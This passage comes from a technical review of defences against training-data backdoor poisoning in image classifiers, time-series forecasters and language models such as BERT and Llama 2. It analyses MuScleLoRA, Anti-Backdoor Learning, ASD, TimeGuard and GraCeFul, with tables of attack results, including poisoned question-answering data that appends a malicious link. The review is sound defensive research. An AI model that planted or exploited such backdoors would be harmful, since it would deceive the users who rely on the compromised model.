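The model is then updated with ĝ. For example, let g = (3, −4) and g_c = (0, 2). The ordinary projection of g onto g_c is (0, −4), but the absolute value changes this to gₐ = (0, 4). The update therefore follows the trusted data even when the suspect gradient points the opposite way. With μ = 0.1, ĝ is (0.3, 3.2), which includes a small part of the suspect gradient. Wu and colleagues raise μ from 0 to 0.1 during training for BERT, but keep it at 0 for GPT2-XL and Llama 2.

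When μ is 0, the trusted samples alone set the direction of every update, and the suspect data affect only its length. The results on those two models are therefore weak evidence about frequency, because the poisoned gradient could not push the model towards the trigger's rule. The biblical-style trigger still had a 39% attack success rate on Llama 2 under the full defence. Rewriting a negative review in biblical style may obscure its sentiment, so that a model trained on clean data would misclassify many of these reviews too. This explanation is more likely than the higher mapping frequency that Wu and colleagues again suggest, but they do not report a clean model's error rate on these reviews, which would be the right baseline.

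### What each component contributes

Wu and colleagues removed the components one at a time to measure each one's effect. The table gives attack success rates for BERT on the SST-2 film reviews, and the last column gives clean accuracy under the word attack. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Word | Sentence | Grammar | Style | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.6 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 77.2 | 91.3 |
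| Alignment only | 90.1 | 100 | 86.4 | 70.6 | 91.4 |
| Low-rank weights only | 65.6 | 96.2 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 89.1 |
| Low-rank weights and scaling | 42.8 | 75.2 | 37.4 | 54.2 | 87.6 |
| Low-rank weights and alignment | 24.9 | 20.1 | 38.9 | 45.8 | 83.2 |
| All three | 12.9 | 19.0 | 25.1 | 33.2 | 86.5 |

The fairest test of the frequency explanation is to add scaling to low-rank weights, without any trusted data. For the word trigger, adding scaling reduced attack success by 23 percentage points, which is the direction the explanation predicts. Adding alignment instead reduced it by 41 points. For the sentence trigger, scaling reduced it by 21 points and alignment by 76.

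Scaling had a much less consistent effect in other settings. Wu and colleagues ran the same comparison on AG News, a dataset of news stories in four categories, and on three other models (a larger BERT and two sizes of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT). With the four triggers, this makes 20 comparisons. Scaling lowered attack success in 16 of them and raised it in 4, with a median reduction of about 3 percentage points. Alignment lowered it in all 20, with a median reduction of about 40 points. On AG News, the sentence trigger still succeeded 99.9% of the time with scaling, but only 4.1% with alignment.

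So trusted data accounts for most of the protection. It is not enough by itself, since alignment barely helped when all of BERT's weights were trainable, perhaps because an unrestricted model can learn the backdoor from the small share of the suspect gradient that μ lets through.

Scaling had a more reliable effect on clean accuracy. When Wu and colleagues added it to low-rank weights and alignment, clean accuracy rose in all 20 comparisons, by 1 to 8.5 points. Alignment tends to leave the model undertrained on its ordinary task, and scaling recovers some of the lost accuracy.

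The formula suggests that the reason is a change in learning speed that has little to do with frequency. The correction to the layer is R·diag(S)·L, where diag(S) is the diagonal matrix of scaling factors. Because R is trainable, any correction that the model can reach with the scaling factors it can also reach without them. The factors change only how fast it gets there. In plain gradient descent, a factor s multiplies both the gradient of the weights it scales and their effect on the output, so the model learns that part of the correction s² times as fast, or 784 times as fast for s = 28. An optimiser that evens out gradient sizes, such as Adam, would remove one of the two multiplications. Either way, the speed-up applies to both clean and poisoned samples.

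A faster learning rate can't fully explain the effect of scaling. In a separate test on the larger BERT, Wu and colleagues found that raising the overall learning rate increased attack success, whereas adding scaling to the other two components reduced it. They also measured errors by frequency during training and found that scaling made the clean mapping converge sooner and hindered learning of the backdoor mapping, which the model still partly learned.

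Wu and colleagues' explanation for style triggers does not fit their own results. If the style rule is high in frequency, scaling should make it easier to learn. But adding scaling to low-rank weights lowered the style trigger's success rate in all five settings. The largest reduction in the 20 comparisons was on the smaller RoBERTa, where the rate fell from 67% to 40%. The theory also does not predict suitable scaling factors. These differ between models, reaching 28 for BERT but only 4 for Llama 2, and Wu and colleagues say that a defender has to find them by trial training.

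A cleaner experiment would change the frequency bias without using trusted data or restricting the model. For example, researchers could poison an image dataset and train one network on it with ReLU and another with Hat, the activation function that removed the bias in experiments by Hong and colleagues. If triggers are easy to learn because they are low-frequency, the trigger's head start should be much smaller in the Hat network.

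### The retest on question answering

Wu and colleagues tested MuScleLoRA again in their later paper on filtering by gradients, as a baseline for a new defence. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to answer questions, with 10% of the training samples poisoned. The attacker's target was the correct answer followed by an invitation to click on a malicious link. Unlike the single label in the earlier experiments, only the ending of this output is the same for every question.

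The experiments used two datasets of questions without passages, WebQA and FreebaseQA, and two that supply a passage with each question, NQ and CoQA. The triggers were rare words, a sentence, and a pair of words (CBA) that activates the backdoor only when each word appears in its own part of the prompt. The ranges below cover all three attacks, except in the second column, where the model was not fine-tuned.

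| Dataset | Clean accuracy without fine-tuning | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, MuScleLoRA | Attack success, MuScleLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 29% | 46–48% | 22–23% | 0–2% |
| FreebaseQA | 55% | 62–63% | 39–40% | 0% |
| NQ | 60% | 72–74% | 65–66% | 83%, 79%, 12% |
| CoQA | 65% | 71–72% | 62–63% | 86%, 72%, 77% |

On FreebaseQA the defence stopped the attack, but left the model about 15 points less accurate than before fine-tuning. On NQ the defence preserved a little under half of the benefit of fine-tuning, and two of the three attacks still worked about 80% of the time. On CoQA the model lost accuracy and attacks still worked. Results on Vicuna-7B, another language model, were similar. Training on CoQA took 849 minutes with the defence and 252 without it.

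Wu and colleagues conclude that the method restricts training too heavily for this kind of task. The high attack success on NQ and CoQA is harder to explain. If they had kept μ at 0, as they did for Llama 2 in the first paper, the model should never have learned to produce the link. They presumably let some of the suspect gradient through, but they don't report the value of μ for the retest. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which proposes a different defence, also found that MuScleLoRA reduced attack success in generation tasks.

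### A decoy branch for the trigger

MuScleLoRA tries to stop the model learning the trigger. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead add a shallow branch to an image classifier, intended to learn the trigger in place of the main network. The branch runs alongside the main network, from the image straight to the final classification layer. They train both together on the poisoned data and then delete the shallow branch. The method needs no trusted samples.

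The method grew out of an experiment on CIFAR-10 that averaged the predictions of a shallow branch and a main branch with equal weights. Early in training, under five attacks, the shallow branch had the higher attack success rate and the main branch had the higher clean accuracy. This difference did not last, and after full training with no further measures, the average attack success rate on the main branch was 91%.

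To make the separation permanent, Zhu and colleagues add four terms to the loss after the first epoch. Two reward the branches for having different features and predictions on the same image. A third pushes each branch's features away from the other's class averages from the previous epoch, and a fourth keeps the shallow branch close to its own previous averages. With all four terms, average attack success fell to 0.5%. Leaving some out usually made the defence fail against at least two of the five attacks.

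The weights of the two branches also vary from sample to sample. If E(P) is the entropy of a branch's prediction, which is high when the branch is unsure, the main branch gets the weight

w_o = E(P_o) / (E(P_o) + E(P_h)),

where o marks the main branch and h the shallow one. If the main branch has entropy 1.2 and the shallow branch 0.3, the main branch gets a weight of 0.8. The less certain branch thus has more influence on the combined prediction, which gives the main network a chance to learn easy clean images that the shallow branch learned first. With equal fixed weights, the defence still blocked the square trigger, but clean accuracy was only 82%, compared with about 90% for the full method.

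Zhu and colleagues explain the shallow branch's early lead through its gradient,

∇θ_h L = w_h · ∇z_h L · W · ∂f_h/∂θ_h,

where θ_h are the branch's parameters, f_h its features, z_h its class scores and W the weights of the shared final layer. The main branch has the same formula with its own quantities. Poisoned samples all contain a similar pattern and have the same label, so their gradients add up, while the gradients of varied clean images partly cancel. This is essentially the earlier kernel calculation for samples that share a feature, and it doesn't involve frequency.

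The adding up happens in both branches, so it cannot explain why the shallow branch learns the trigger first. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the last factor, ∂f_h/∂θ_h, which they argue is much larger in the shallow branch for poisoned images, partly because that branch's attention layers amplify the region containing the trigger. They assert this inequality without proving it or measuring the factor directly.

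They measured the ratio between the two branches' gradients with respect to their class scores. The ratio was about 1 before training. Within six epochs, it exceeded 20 for poisoned images with the square trigger and 1,000 for some clean-label attacks, but stayed near 1 for clean images. Averaging the predictions could produce much of this growth. With two classes and equal weights, each branch's gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that branch gives the training label. If the shallow branch gives a poisoned image's training label a probability of 0.9 and the main branch gives it 0.001, the ratio is about 90. Any small early lead would grow this way, whatever caused it.

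On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. Training a smaller network took 1,332 seconds with the method and 1,052 without it. Zhu and colleagues also designed three attacks against their own defence, including one that chose triggers to make the poisoned samples slow to learn. None succeeded more than 2% of the time, apparently because triggers optimised against one trained network lost the properties they were optimised for when the defender trained another. A slow-to-learn trigger that carried over between networks would be a harder test of the defence.

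Even with a low attack success rate, a model trained this way may still assign images with the trigger to a wrong class other than the one the attacker chose. Zhu and colleagues report that the main branch often assigns poisoned training images to an arbitrary wrong class with high confidence, because disagreeing with the shallow branch lowers its loss. Measuring accuracy on triggered test images against their true labels would show how often this happens.

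### Simplicity bias and spectral bias

Zhu and colleagues attribute the shallow branch's preference to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit data with simple functions. They cite *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), by Harshay Shah and colleagues, which studies datasets where several features each predict the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simplest feature. Scrambling all the others left their performance perfect, while scrambling the simplest one reduced it to chance.

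Dirty-label backdoor data differ from those datasets because the ordinary content of a poisoned image points to a class other than its assigned label. To fit that label, a network has to use the trigger or memorise the image, however simple or complex the trigger is. Clean-label attacks are closer to those datasets, because the content and the trigger both predict the label, but the trigger appears in only part of the target class. When Zhu and colleagues put triggers on 10% of the target-class images, one clean-label attack succeeded 48% of the time and another only 1.8%, so a simple feature can evidently be too rare for the network to rely on.

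How simplicity bias relates to spectral bias depends on the definition of simplicity. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) treats the low-frequency preference that Rahaman and colleagues found as one example of simplicity bias. *Neural Redshift* (2024) defines the two separately, and finds that common architectures have some form of spectral bias even without gradient descent. This form concerns which functions a network tends to represent rather than the order in which training fits them. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes measuring simplicity by frequency, whereas earlier work used other measures, such as how straight the boundary between classes is.

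These measures can disagree about a trigger. A faint pattern spread over the whole image may need only a linear detector, which makes it simple by the straight-line measure, but it requires a high mapping frequency by the earlier argument from trigger length. Spectral bias predicts that the network will learn such a trigger slowly, whereas simplicity bias predicts that it will learn it quickly. Zhu and colleagues measure neither the frequency nor the simplicity of their triggers, so their results can't show which prediction is right. Calling a trigger simple because a shallow branch learned it first would be circular, since simplicity is supposed to explain why it was learned first.

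Their tests of different shallow branches also complicate the simplicity account. Every version worked for plain triggers such as a square. The table gives attack success for two harder attacks: WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and Dynamic, which gives each image a different trigger.

| Shallow branch | WaNet | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Two blocks (standard) | 1.3% | 1.1% |
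| Two blocks without attention | 81.4% | 88.1% |
| Three blocks | 80.4% | 65.2% |

Zhu and colleagues explain that the weaker branches fail to learn these triggers reliably. The three-block branch learns them quickly, but its confident predictions shift too much weight to the main network, which then also learns the backdoor. So the simplest branch is not the best decoy, and the right size depends on the attack. Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting the branch when new attacks appear. But a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure attack success, and so cannot directly tell which size is right.

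## Finding poisoned samples by how early they are fitted

Zhu and colleagues' shallow branch uses early learning indirectly, by absorbing the trigger before the main network does. A more direct method is to record the loss on each training sample and suspect those whose loss falls fastest. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had already examined the training loss on poisoned samples to study how models memorise a trigger. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues used how fast the loss falls to build a defence that needs no trusted data.

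### Loss curves under nine attacks

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, trained a convolutional network on each version, and plotted the average loss on clean and poisoned samples separately. Under every attack, the loss on poisoned samples fell much faster in the first few epochs than the loss on clean samples. Under six attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. It fell more slowly under SIG, which adds a wave pattern to correctly labelled images, and under FC and LBA, which use optimisation to target the network's internal features.

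They think this happens because ordinary photographs include hard cases that take many epochs to fit, while an attack adds an explicit link between one pattern and one label. They argue that an attacker cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn weakens the attack or requires more poisoned samples. That is mostly plausible, although Flynn and colleagues' work on overly strong triggers shows that poisoned samples can be easy to fit even when the attack works poorly.

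Li and colleagues also ran the BadNets attack, which uses a small fixed pattern, at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The loss on poisoned samples fell faster at higher rates. The trigger was the same in all three runs, so mapping frequency cannot explain the difference, but the earlier kernel calculation shows how the number of poisoned samples can. Low frequency may still contribute, but these results show that early learning depends heavily on something else.

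### Ranking samples by their loss

The invented example below has ten CIFAR-10 images, three of them poisoned and labelled "plane". Before training, a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln(10), about 2.3, on every image.

| Rank after epoch 3 | Image | Loss, epoch 3 | Loss, epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat with trigger (poisoned) | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 2 | Ship with trigger (poisoned) | 0.05 | 0.004 |
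| 3 | Plane with many near-copies in the dataset | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| 4 | Frog on a plain background | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| 5 | Dog with partly hidden trigger (poisoned) | 0.60 | 0.010 |
| 6 | Car | 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 7 | Horse | 0.95 | 0.008 |
| 8 | Truck | 1.20 | 0.012 |
| 9 | Deer in shadow | 1.65 | 0.030 |
| 10 | Bird in an unusual pose | 2.10 | 0.210 |

A defender who flags the three images with the lowest losses after epoch 3 catches two of the three poisoned images and raises one false alarm, the plane. The plane has near-copies, and an update on any one of them also improves the fit on the others, as happens with images that share a trigger. Recall and precision are both 67%, and the false positive rate is one in seven, or 14%. Flagging only two images would give perfect precision. To catch the third poisoned image, the dog, the defender would have to flag five images, including the frog,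 a clean image that is easy to fit.

By epoch 20 the ranking is useless. The network has fitted nearly everything, and the three lowest losses all belong to clean images.

Real networks behave much the same way. Li and colleagues trained networks normally on data with 10% BadNets poison and took the 1% of samples with the lowest loss after epoch 20. Only 26% of these were poisoned on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 10% for random selection. On GTSRB, a traffic sign dataset, 89% were poisoned.

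Filtering earlier, say after epoch 5, would avoid some of the overlap. Li and colleagues reject this because some poisoned samples still have a high loss at that point, which the average curve does not show, and some attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images. A filter that misses a small share of the poisoned samples can therefore leave enough for the attack to work.

### Holding the loss near a threshold

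Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) keeps the two groups apart with a step called local gradient ascent. For the first 20 epochs, the network minimises the average of

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ,

where ℓ is the loss on a sample and γ is a threshold, set to 0.5. If a sample's loss is 0.8, training lowers it as usual. If it is 0.3, the sign is negative and training raises it. With cross-entropy, a loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the sample's label a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

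The rule treats clean and poisoned samples alike. It stops the clean losses from settling near zero, but according to Li and colleagues, the poisoned losses fall fast enough to get past the threshold. This doesn't explain why the upward steps don't also hold the poisoned samples back. Still, with γ at 0.5, every sample that ABL isolated in the BadNets tests on all three datasets was poisoned. Flooding, an existing technique against overfitting that also stops the loss from falling below a set level, worked nearly as well, so the exact form of the rule probably doesn't matter.

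After epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10 that is 500 images out of 50,000. At a poison rate of 10% there are 5,000 poisoned images, so recall is at most 10%, and at least 4,500 remain in the training data. ABL therefore uses the isolated samples to correct the model instead of trying to clean the dataset. It trains normally on all the data for another 60 epochs, which restores clean accuracy, and then spends the last 20 epochs minimising

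(average loss on the remaining samples) − (average loss on the isolated samples).

The second term pushes the network away from the labels of the isolated samples. Because the poisoned samples share a target label and usually a trigger, breaking the link between trigger and label on 500 of them also weakens it on the others.

Most of the protection comes from this unlearning stage. When Li and colleagues discarded the isolated 1% and retrained from scratch, the BadNets attack still succeeded 100% of the time. ABL's unlearning reduced that to 3%. Discarding 20% of the data before retraining lowered attack success to 11%, but at least half of the images discarded this way are clean.

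### The results of 2021

The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 for the nine attacks with loss curves.

| Attack | Trigger | Loss near zero after two epochs | No defence | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small grid | Yes | 100% | 3.0% |
| Trojan | Watermark | Yes | 100% | 3.8% |
| Blend | Random pixels mixed into the image | Yes | 100% | 16.2% |
| Dynamic | Different for each image | Yes | 100% | 18.5% |
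| DFST | Change of image style | Yes | 99.8% | 5.3% |
| CL | Grid and noise, correct labels | Yes | 99.8% | 0% |
| SIG | Wave pattern, correct labels | No | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| FC | Found by optimisation | No | 88.5% | 0.1% |
| LBA | Found by optimisation | No | 99.1% | 0.1% |

With a tenth attack included, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%, probably because ABL used data augmentation during its middle 60 epochs and the undefended networks did not. Average attack success also fell on GTSRB and the ImageNet subset, from over 99% to 7.3% and 6.0% respectively. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, where every isolated sample is a false alarm, ABL lowered accuracy by less than one point.

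In Li and colleagues' table, ABL almost eliminated the three attacks whose loss fell slowest, while Blend and Dynamic, whose loss vanished within two epochs, still succeeded 16% and 18% of the time. These results don't support their conclusion that stronger attacks are easier to detect and disrupt. Finding some poisoned samples early is evidently not enough if they are a poor guide to the rest. Each image in the Dynamic attack has its own trigger, so unlearning 500 of them may not carry over well to the others. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend's mixed-in pattern resembles features of clean images, which makes it harder to isolate and unlearn.

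The clean-label results may be too favourable. The stated poison rate for SIG and CL is also 10%, and if that is a share of the whole dataset, it amounts to every image in the target class. A trigger that appears on the whole class predicts its label perfectly. When only part of the class carries the trigger, the network can fit those images from their ordinary content, so their loss need not fall early. CL counters this by adding noise that makes the content harder to use, so the network relies more on the trigger. This probably explains why the loss on CL's poisoned images fell so fast.

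ABL also reduced attack success rates at other poison rates. With 1% of the data poisoned, it reduced the success rate of BadNets to 3% and that of Dynamic to 13%. At 50%, it still reduced the success rates of the four attacks tested to between 5% and 27%. It failed against Blend and Dynamic at 70%, though a dataset that badly poisoned has little value. Very low poison rates are a greater concern, since with 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, at least 450 of the 500 isolated samples would be clean.

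### Retests on harder datasets

ABL did much worse in *SoK*, a large comparison by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025). They surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and tested some of the defences against five attacks, using four network architectures and each defence's default settings. ABL was the most recent of the five defences most often used as baselines. The table gives its average clean accuracy.

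| Poison rate | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| 0.5% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 64.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 53.1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17.9% | 0.1% |

Random guessing among the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K gives an accuracy of 0.1%, so the poisoned models there were useless as classifiers. Attack success was 0% at poison rates of 0.5% and 1%, which looks like a perfect defence unless clean accuracy is also checked. At a poison rate of 20%, attack success was 100%, presumably because the broken models assigned every image to the target class.

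Unlearning clean samples by mistake doesn't easily explain the collapse. If it were the cause, the damage should be greatest with no poison, when all the isolated samples are clean, but accuracy in that case was about the same as without a defence. The unlearning stage may instead be unstable. Nothing limits how far the loss on the isolated samples can rise, and their updates reinforce each other when the samples share a trigger. Abad and colleagues do not test this, and the unpoisoned runs may also have differed in some other way.

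They acknowledge that default settings probably understate how well several defences work, and ABL seems to be one of them. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) found in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* that ABL is sensitive to its settings, and searched for the best ones before comparing it with their own method. A defender who does not know the trigger could not do this search.

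### Splitting the dataset more than once

ABL divides the data only once. ASD, a method from Gao and colleagues, divides it again at every epoch into a clean pool, which is used with its labels, and a polluted pool, which is used without them. The network still learns features from the polluted images, but without their labels it cannot learn from them to link the trigger to the target. ASD starts with ten trusted images per class.

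In ordinary training, the network learns the trigger early, so poisoned samples soon have low losses. ASD ignores the suspect labels, so its network has not learned the trigger, and an image of a cat with the trigger and the label "plane" has a high loss. ASD therefore adds the samples with the lowest losses to the clean pool, first an equal number from each class and later half of the whole dataset. Easy images and duplicates, which cause false alarms in ABL, are among the first samples that ASD accepts as clean.

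Hard clean samples are now a problem because they also have high losses. Gao and colleagues separate them from the poisoned samples by measuring how quickly each sample's loss falls. They make a temporary copy of the network, train its last three layers for one epoch on the entire dataset with all its labels, and compare each sample's loss before and after. Suppose a bird in an unusual pose and a poisoned cat both start with a loss of 4. After the extra epoch, the bird's loss might be 3.2 and the cat's 0.1. The bird goes into the clean pool because its loss fell less. The defender then discards the copy, which has learned the backdoor.

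In Gao and colleagues' BadNets test, the losses on poisoned samples dropped to about zero within that one epoch, while those on hard clean samples fell much less. This is perhaps the clearest use of early learning in a defence, because it measures the speed of fitting after the network has already learned most of the ordinary task. Gao and colleagues report that ASD outperformed four earlier defences, including ABL, across six attacks. They also report that it separated clean from poisoned samples under WaNet, the image-warping attack, where ABL left many of their losses overlapping. Unusual clean images that share a distinctive feature could still cause false alarms, since one epoch might be enough to learn that feature too.

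*Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) also argues against dividing the data only once, because this regularly flags clean samples as poisoned. Its method divides the data provisionally, then repeats the isolation, using differences between the two groups' distributions to improve the division each time.

### Following each sample through training

*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) targets clean-label attacks by recording how individual training samples affect the parameter updates over time, which a loss curve does not show. It attributes poisoning influence to particular samples and flags the riskiest for removal. This could help where loss fails, because a correctly labelled poisoned image may be fitted at an ordinary speed and still move the parameters towards responding to the trigger. The method requires much more record-keeping than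 tracking loss, since a loss is one number per sample and an update involves every parameter.

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* proposes Telltale, a method that examines each sample's training trajectory "in the spectrum domain" and needs no trusted data. The paper reports differences between poisoned and clean samples that are not apparent in the original trajectories. Frequency here describes how a trajectory varies over training time. A loss that drops smoothly has mostly slow components, and one that jumps up and down between epochs has fast ones. Epochs have a natural order, unlike the entries of a gradient, so the transform has a clear meaning. But it does not measure mapping frequency either, because a network could fit a low-frequency rule while its loss jumps up and down.

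### Forecasting with time series

*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where early learning fails as a signal of poisoning. The models forecast several related quantities at once, such as readings from many traffic sensors, and each quantity is a channel. The attacker picks moments in the training data and, in some channels, replaces the values just before each moment with a trigger and the values just after it with a chosen pattern. In the main experiments, the attacker alters 3% of the moments and 30% of the channels.

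When Nguyen and colleagues trained a forecaster on a weather dataset, the losses on poisoned and clean samples became similar within the first few epochs. They suggest two causes. First, a forecaster predicts continuous values, so the loss does not depend on choosing a single target class. Second, the training samples are overlapping windows from the same series, so many windows contain part of a trigger or part of the attacker's pattern, which makes the distinction between clean and poisoned samples less clear.

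TimeGuard, their defence, makes a separate decision about each channel of each window, so that one poisoned channel does not condemn the others. It builds an initial trusted pool from windows that pass two tests:

1. A second network, trained for ten epochs, can reconstruct the past from the future with a low loss. The attacker plants a link from past to future, which need not work in reverse.
2. The window does not closely resemble its nearest neighbours. Poisoned windows in the affected channels tend to look alike, especially around the boundary between past and future.

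The forecaster trains on this pool, which then grows to half of the data. At each update, TimeGuard first selects windows that differ from their neighbours and then adds the ones with the lowest loss to the pool. As in ASD, a low loss is a sign of clean data, because the forecaster has trained mainly on samples that the defender trusts.

The next table gives errors on PEMS03, a traffic dataset, averaged over three forecasting models. The error on triggered inputs is low when the forecast follows the attacker's pattern, so a defender wants it to be high. PDB, the strongest earlier defence in the comparison, requires trusted data.

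| Defence | Error on clean inputs | Triggered, Random | Triggered, FreqBack-TSF | Triggered, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 17.8 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| ABL | 18.6–19.6 | 19.1 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| PDB | 18.6–19.5 | 54.7 | 26.0 | 22.4 |
| TimeGuard | 17.6–18.0 | 104.7 | 57.8 | 39.3 |

ABL hardly moved the forecasts away from the attacker's pattern and made ordinary forecasts worse. TimeGuard's error on triggered inputs was on average about twice that of PDB, and it barely affected clean forecasts. However, this error measures only the distance from the attacker's pattern, so a forecast with a large error could still be far from the truth. The gain depends on the dataset. On ETTm1 under BackTime, TimeGuard raised the triggered error only from 0.81 to 1.44, about the same as PDB, and increased the clean error by 14%. Training with TimeGuard on PEMS03 took about 58% longer than training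 without a defence.

When Nguyen and colleagues removed the reverse-forecasting test from TimeGuard, the triggered error on PEMS03 barely changed, at 104.4 under Random and 39.6 under BackTime. Without separate decisions for each channel, the defence failed completely. Selecting windows by loss alone in the later phase reduced the triggered errors to 76.4 and 22.9. Most of the benefit therefore comes from treating channels separately and spotting windows that look alike, and less from how the network learns them.

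### Whether these methods need spectral bias

Li and colleagues attribute the early learning of poisoned samples to the explicit link between trigger and label, while Gao and colleagues only observe that networks fit these samples quickly. Neither group measures mapping frequency, and the steps of their algorithms do not depend on spectral bias.

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to a theory that involves the smoothness of the backdoor mapping. They treat the forecaster as a kernel regressor, which predicts by averaging the training outputs and gives more weight to similar inputs. If T(x) is the attacker's desired output for a triggered input x, they prove that the distance between the prediction and T(x) is at most

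N_b M ε / (N_p exp(−γσ²)) + Lσ.

N_p and N_b are the numbers of poisoned and other samples, and σ is the typical distance from x to the poisoned samples. M is an upper bound on the distance between the other samples' outputs and T(x), ε is the largest similarity between x and any of those samples, and γ here sets how fast similarity falls with distance. L is the Lipschitz constant of T. A smooth backdoor mapping has a small L, which tightens the bound. But the bound also tightens when the poisoned samples are numerous or close together, and TimeGuard uses only their closeness. The result applies to the finished predictor, so it doesn't show the order in which samples are learned.

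The frequency explanation would be useful to a defender if it predicted which poisoned samples a loss-based method will miss. The argument from trigger length predicts that the method will miss samples with faint triggers, because networks fit them late. Li and colleagues' nine attacks cannot test this prediction because they differ in labels and trigger design as well as in strength. A fair test would vary the strength of one trigger, keep the poison rate and labels fixed, and record when the loss on each poisoned sample falls.

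Poison can also be slow to learn because it is rare. In Seddik and Seddik's model with feature learning, a trigger about 3.2 times as strong makes up for poison that is 100 times rarer. By the fixed-kernel calculation, however, the network would start learning that rarer, stronger trigger ten times more slowly. The two calculations make different assumptions about training, so this is only tentative evidence that rare, conspicuous triggers could evade defences that rely on early learning, even though a stronger trigger should teach a lower-frequency rule.

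## Finding poisoned samples by clustering their gradients

A defender who ranks samples by loss must first train a network on the suspect data, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model. GraCeFul, a method by Wu and colleagues, avoids this step. It computes the gradient that each sample would contribute at the start of fine-tuning, sorts the samples into two groups by gradient, and discards the smaller group. Wu and colleagues developed it because they believed that the backdoor mapping's low frequency makes a model learn it faster. GraCeFul found nearly all the poisoned samples in their tests, but its frequency step probably contributed little to this result.

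### How GraCeFul works

For Llama-2-7B, the method has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the model's output layer, one training sample at a time. With 32,000 vocabulary items and 4,096 internal features, each gradient has about 131 million numbers.
2. Apply a two-dimensional DCT to each table and keep the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction. This leaves 1/64 of the coefficients, or about 2 million.
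3. Use principal component analysis to reduce each sample to 32 numbers.
4. Merge the most similar samples into groups, and the groups into larger groups, until two are left.
5. Discard the smaller group and fine-tune the model on the other.

The fourth step measures the similarity of two gradients by their cosine, which is their dot product divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths. For example, the cosine similarity of (1, 2) and (10, 20) is 1, and that of (1, 2) and (2, −1) is 0. The measure therefore depends on the gradients' directions but not on their sizes.

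The last step assumes that the attacker poisoned fewer than half of the samples. The method always produces two groups, so it discards some data even when nothing is poisoned. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs access to the model's parameters and a lot of memory. At 32-bit precision, one full gradient takes about half a gigabyte, and the retained coefficients for 5,000 samples take about 41 gigabytes.

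### Results on question answering

Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on the same four question-answering datasets and three triggers they used to retest MuScleLoRA, poisoning 10% of the training samples. The strongest earlier method in the comparison was CUBE, from 2022. It trains the model on the suspect data for one epoch, clusters the samples by the model's last hidden state, and treats the outliers as poisoned.

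The table gives results for Llama-2-7B across the three triggers. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last column follows from CUBE's F1 scores and the poison rate.

| Dataset | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | CUBE recall | CUBE F1 | Clean samples CUBE discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 87–89% | 93–94% | 100% | 40–50% | 22–33% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 36–39% | 35–39% |
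| NQ | 98–100% | 99–100% | 100% | 25–70% | 10–66% |
| CoQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31–34% | 44–50% |

Judging by its scores, GraCeFul discarded practically no clean samples. CUBE caught all the poisoned samples but discarded so much clean data that the model learned its ordinary task less well. On NQ with the sentence trigger, the model answered 65% of ordinary questions correctly after filtering with CUBE and 75% after filtering with GraCeFul.

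On WebQA, GraCeFul missed about 40 of the 340 poisoned samples, but the attack success rate after fine-tuning was still 0%. The missed samples made up just over 1% of the remaining data, which may be too little to teach the model the backdoor. Wu and colleagues also count an attack as successful only if the output matches the expected text exactly, so their measure could overlook a partly learned backdoor.

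On CoQA, GraCeFul took 40 minutes before fine-tuning and CUBE took 114. The total including fine-tuning was 274 minutes for GraCeFul, 234 for CUBE and 252 with no defence. CUBE was fastest overall only because it left much less data to train on. The results on Vicuna-7B were similar. GraCeFul still reduced attack success to 0% when its clustering algorithm was replaced with either of two others.

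### What the DCT contributes

Wu and colleagues find that their DCT-transformed gradients separate poisoned samples from clean ones better than CUBE's hidden states do. But this comparison both replaces hidden states with gradients and adds the DCT, and they report no test that clusters the gradients without the DCT. The advantage could come entirely from using gradients. The algebra suggests that it does, but this is an inference, not an experimental result.

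The DCT, with its standard scaling, preserves all distances and angles. For a list of two numbers, it turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). The lists (3, 1) and (1, 2) become (2.83, 1.41) and (2.12, −0.71), and they are 2.24 apart both before and after. Principal component analysis depends only on such distances, so a full DCT would leave the 32 numbers for each sample unchanged, apart from possible changes of sign, and the clustering would be the same.

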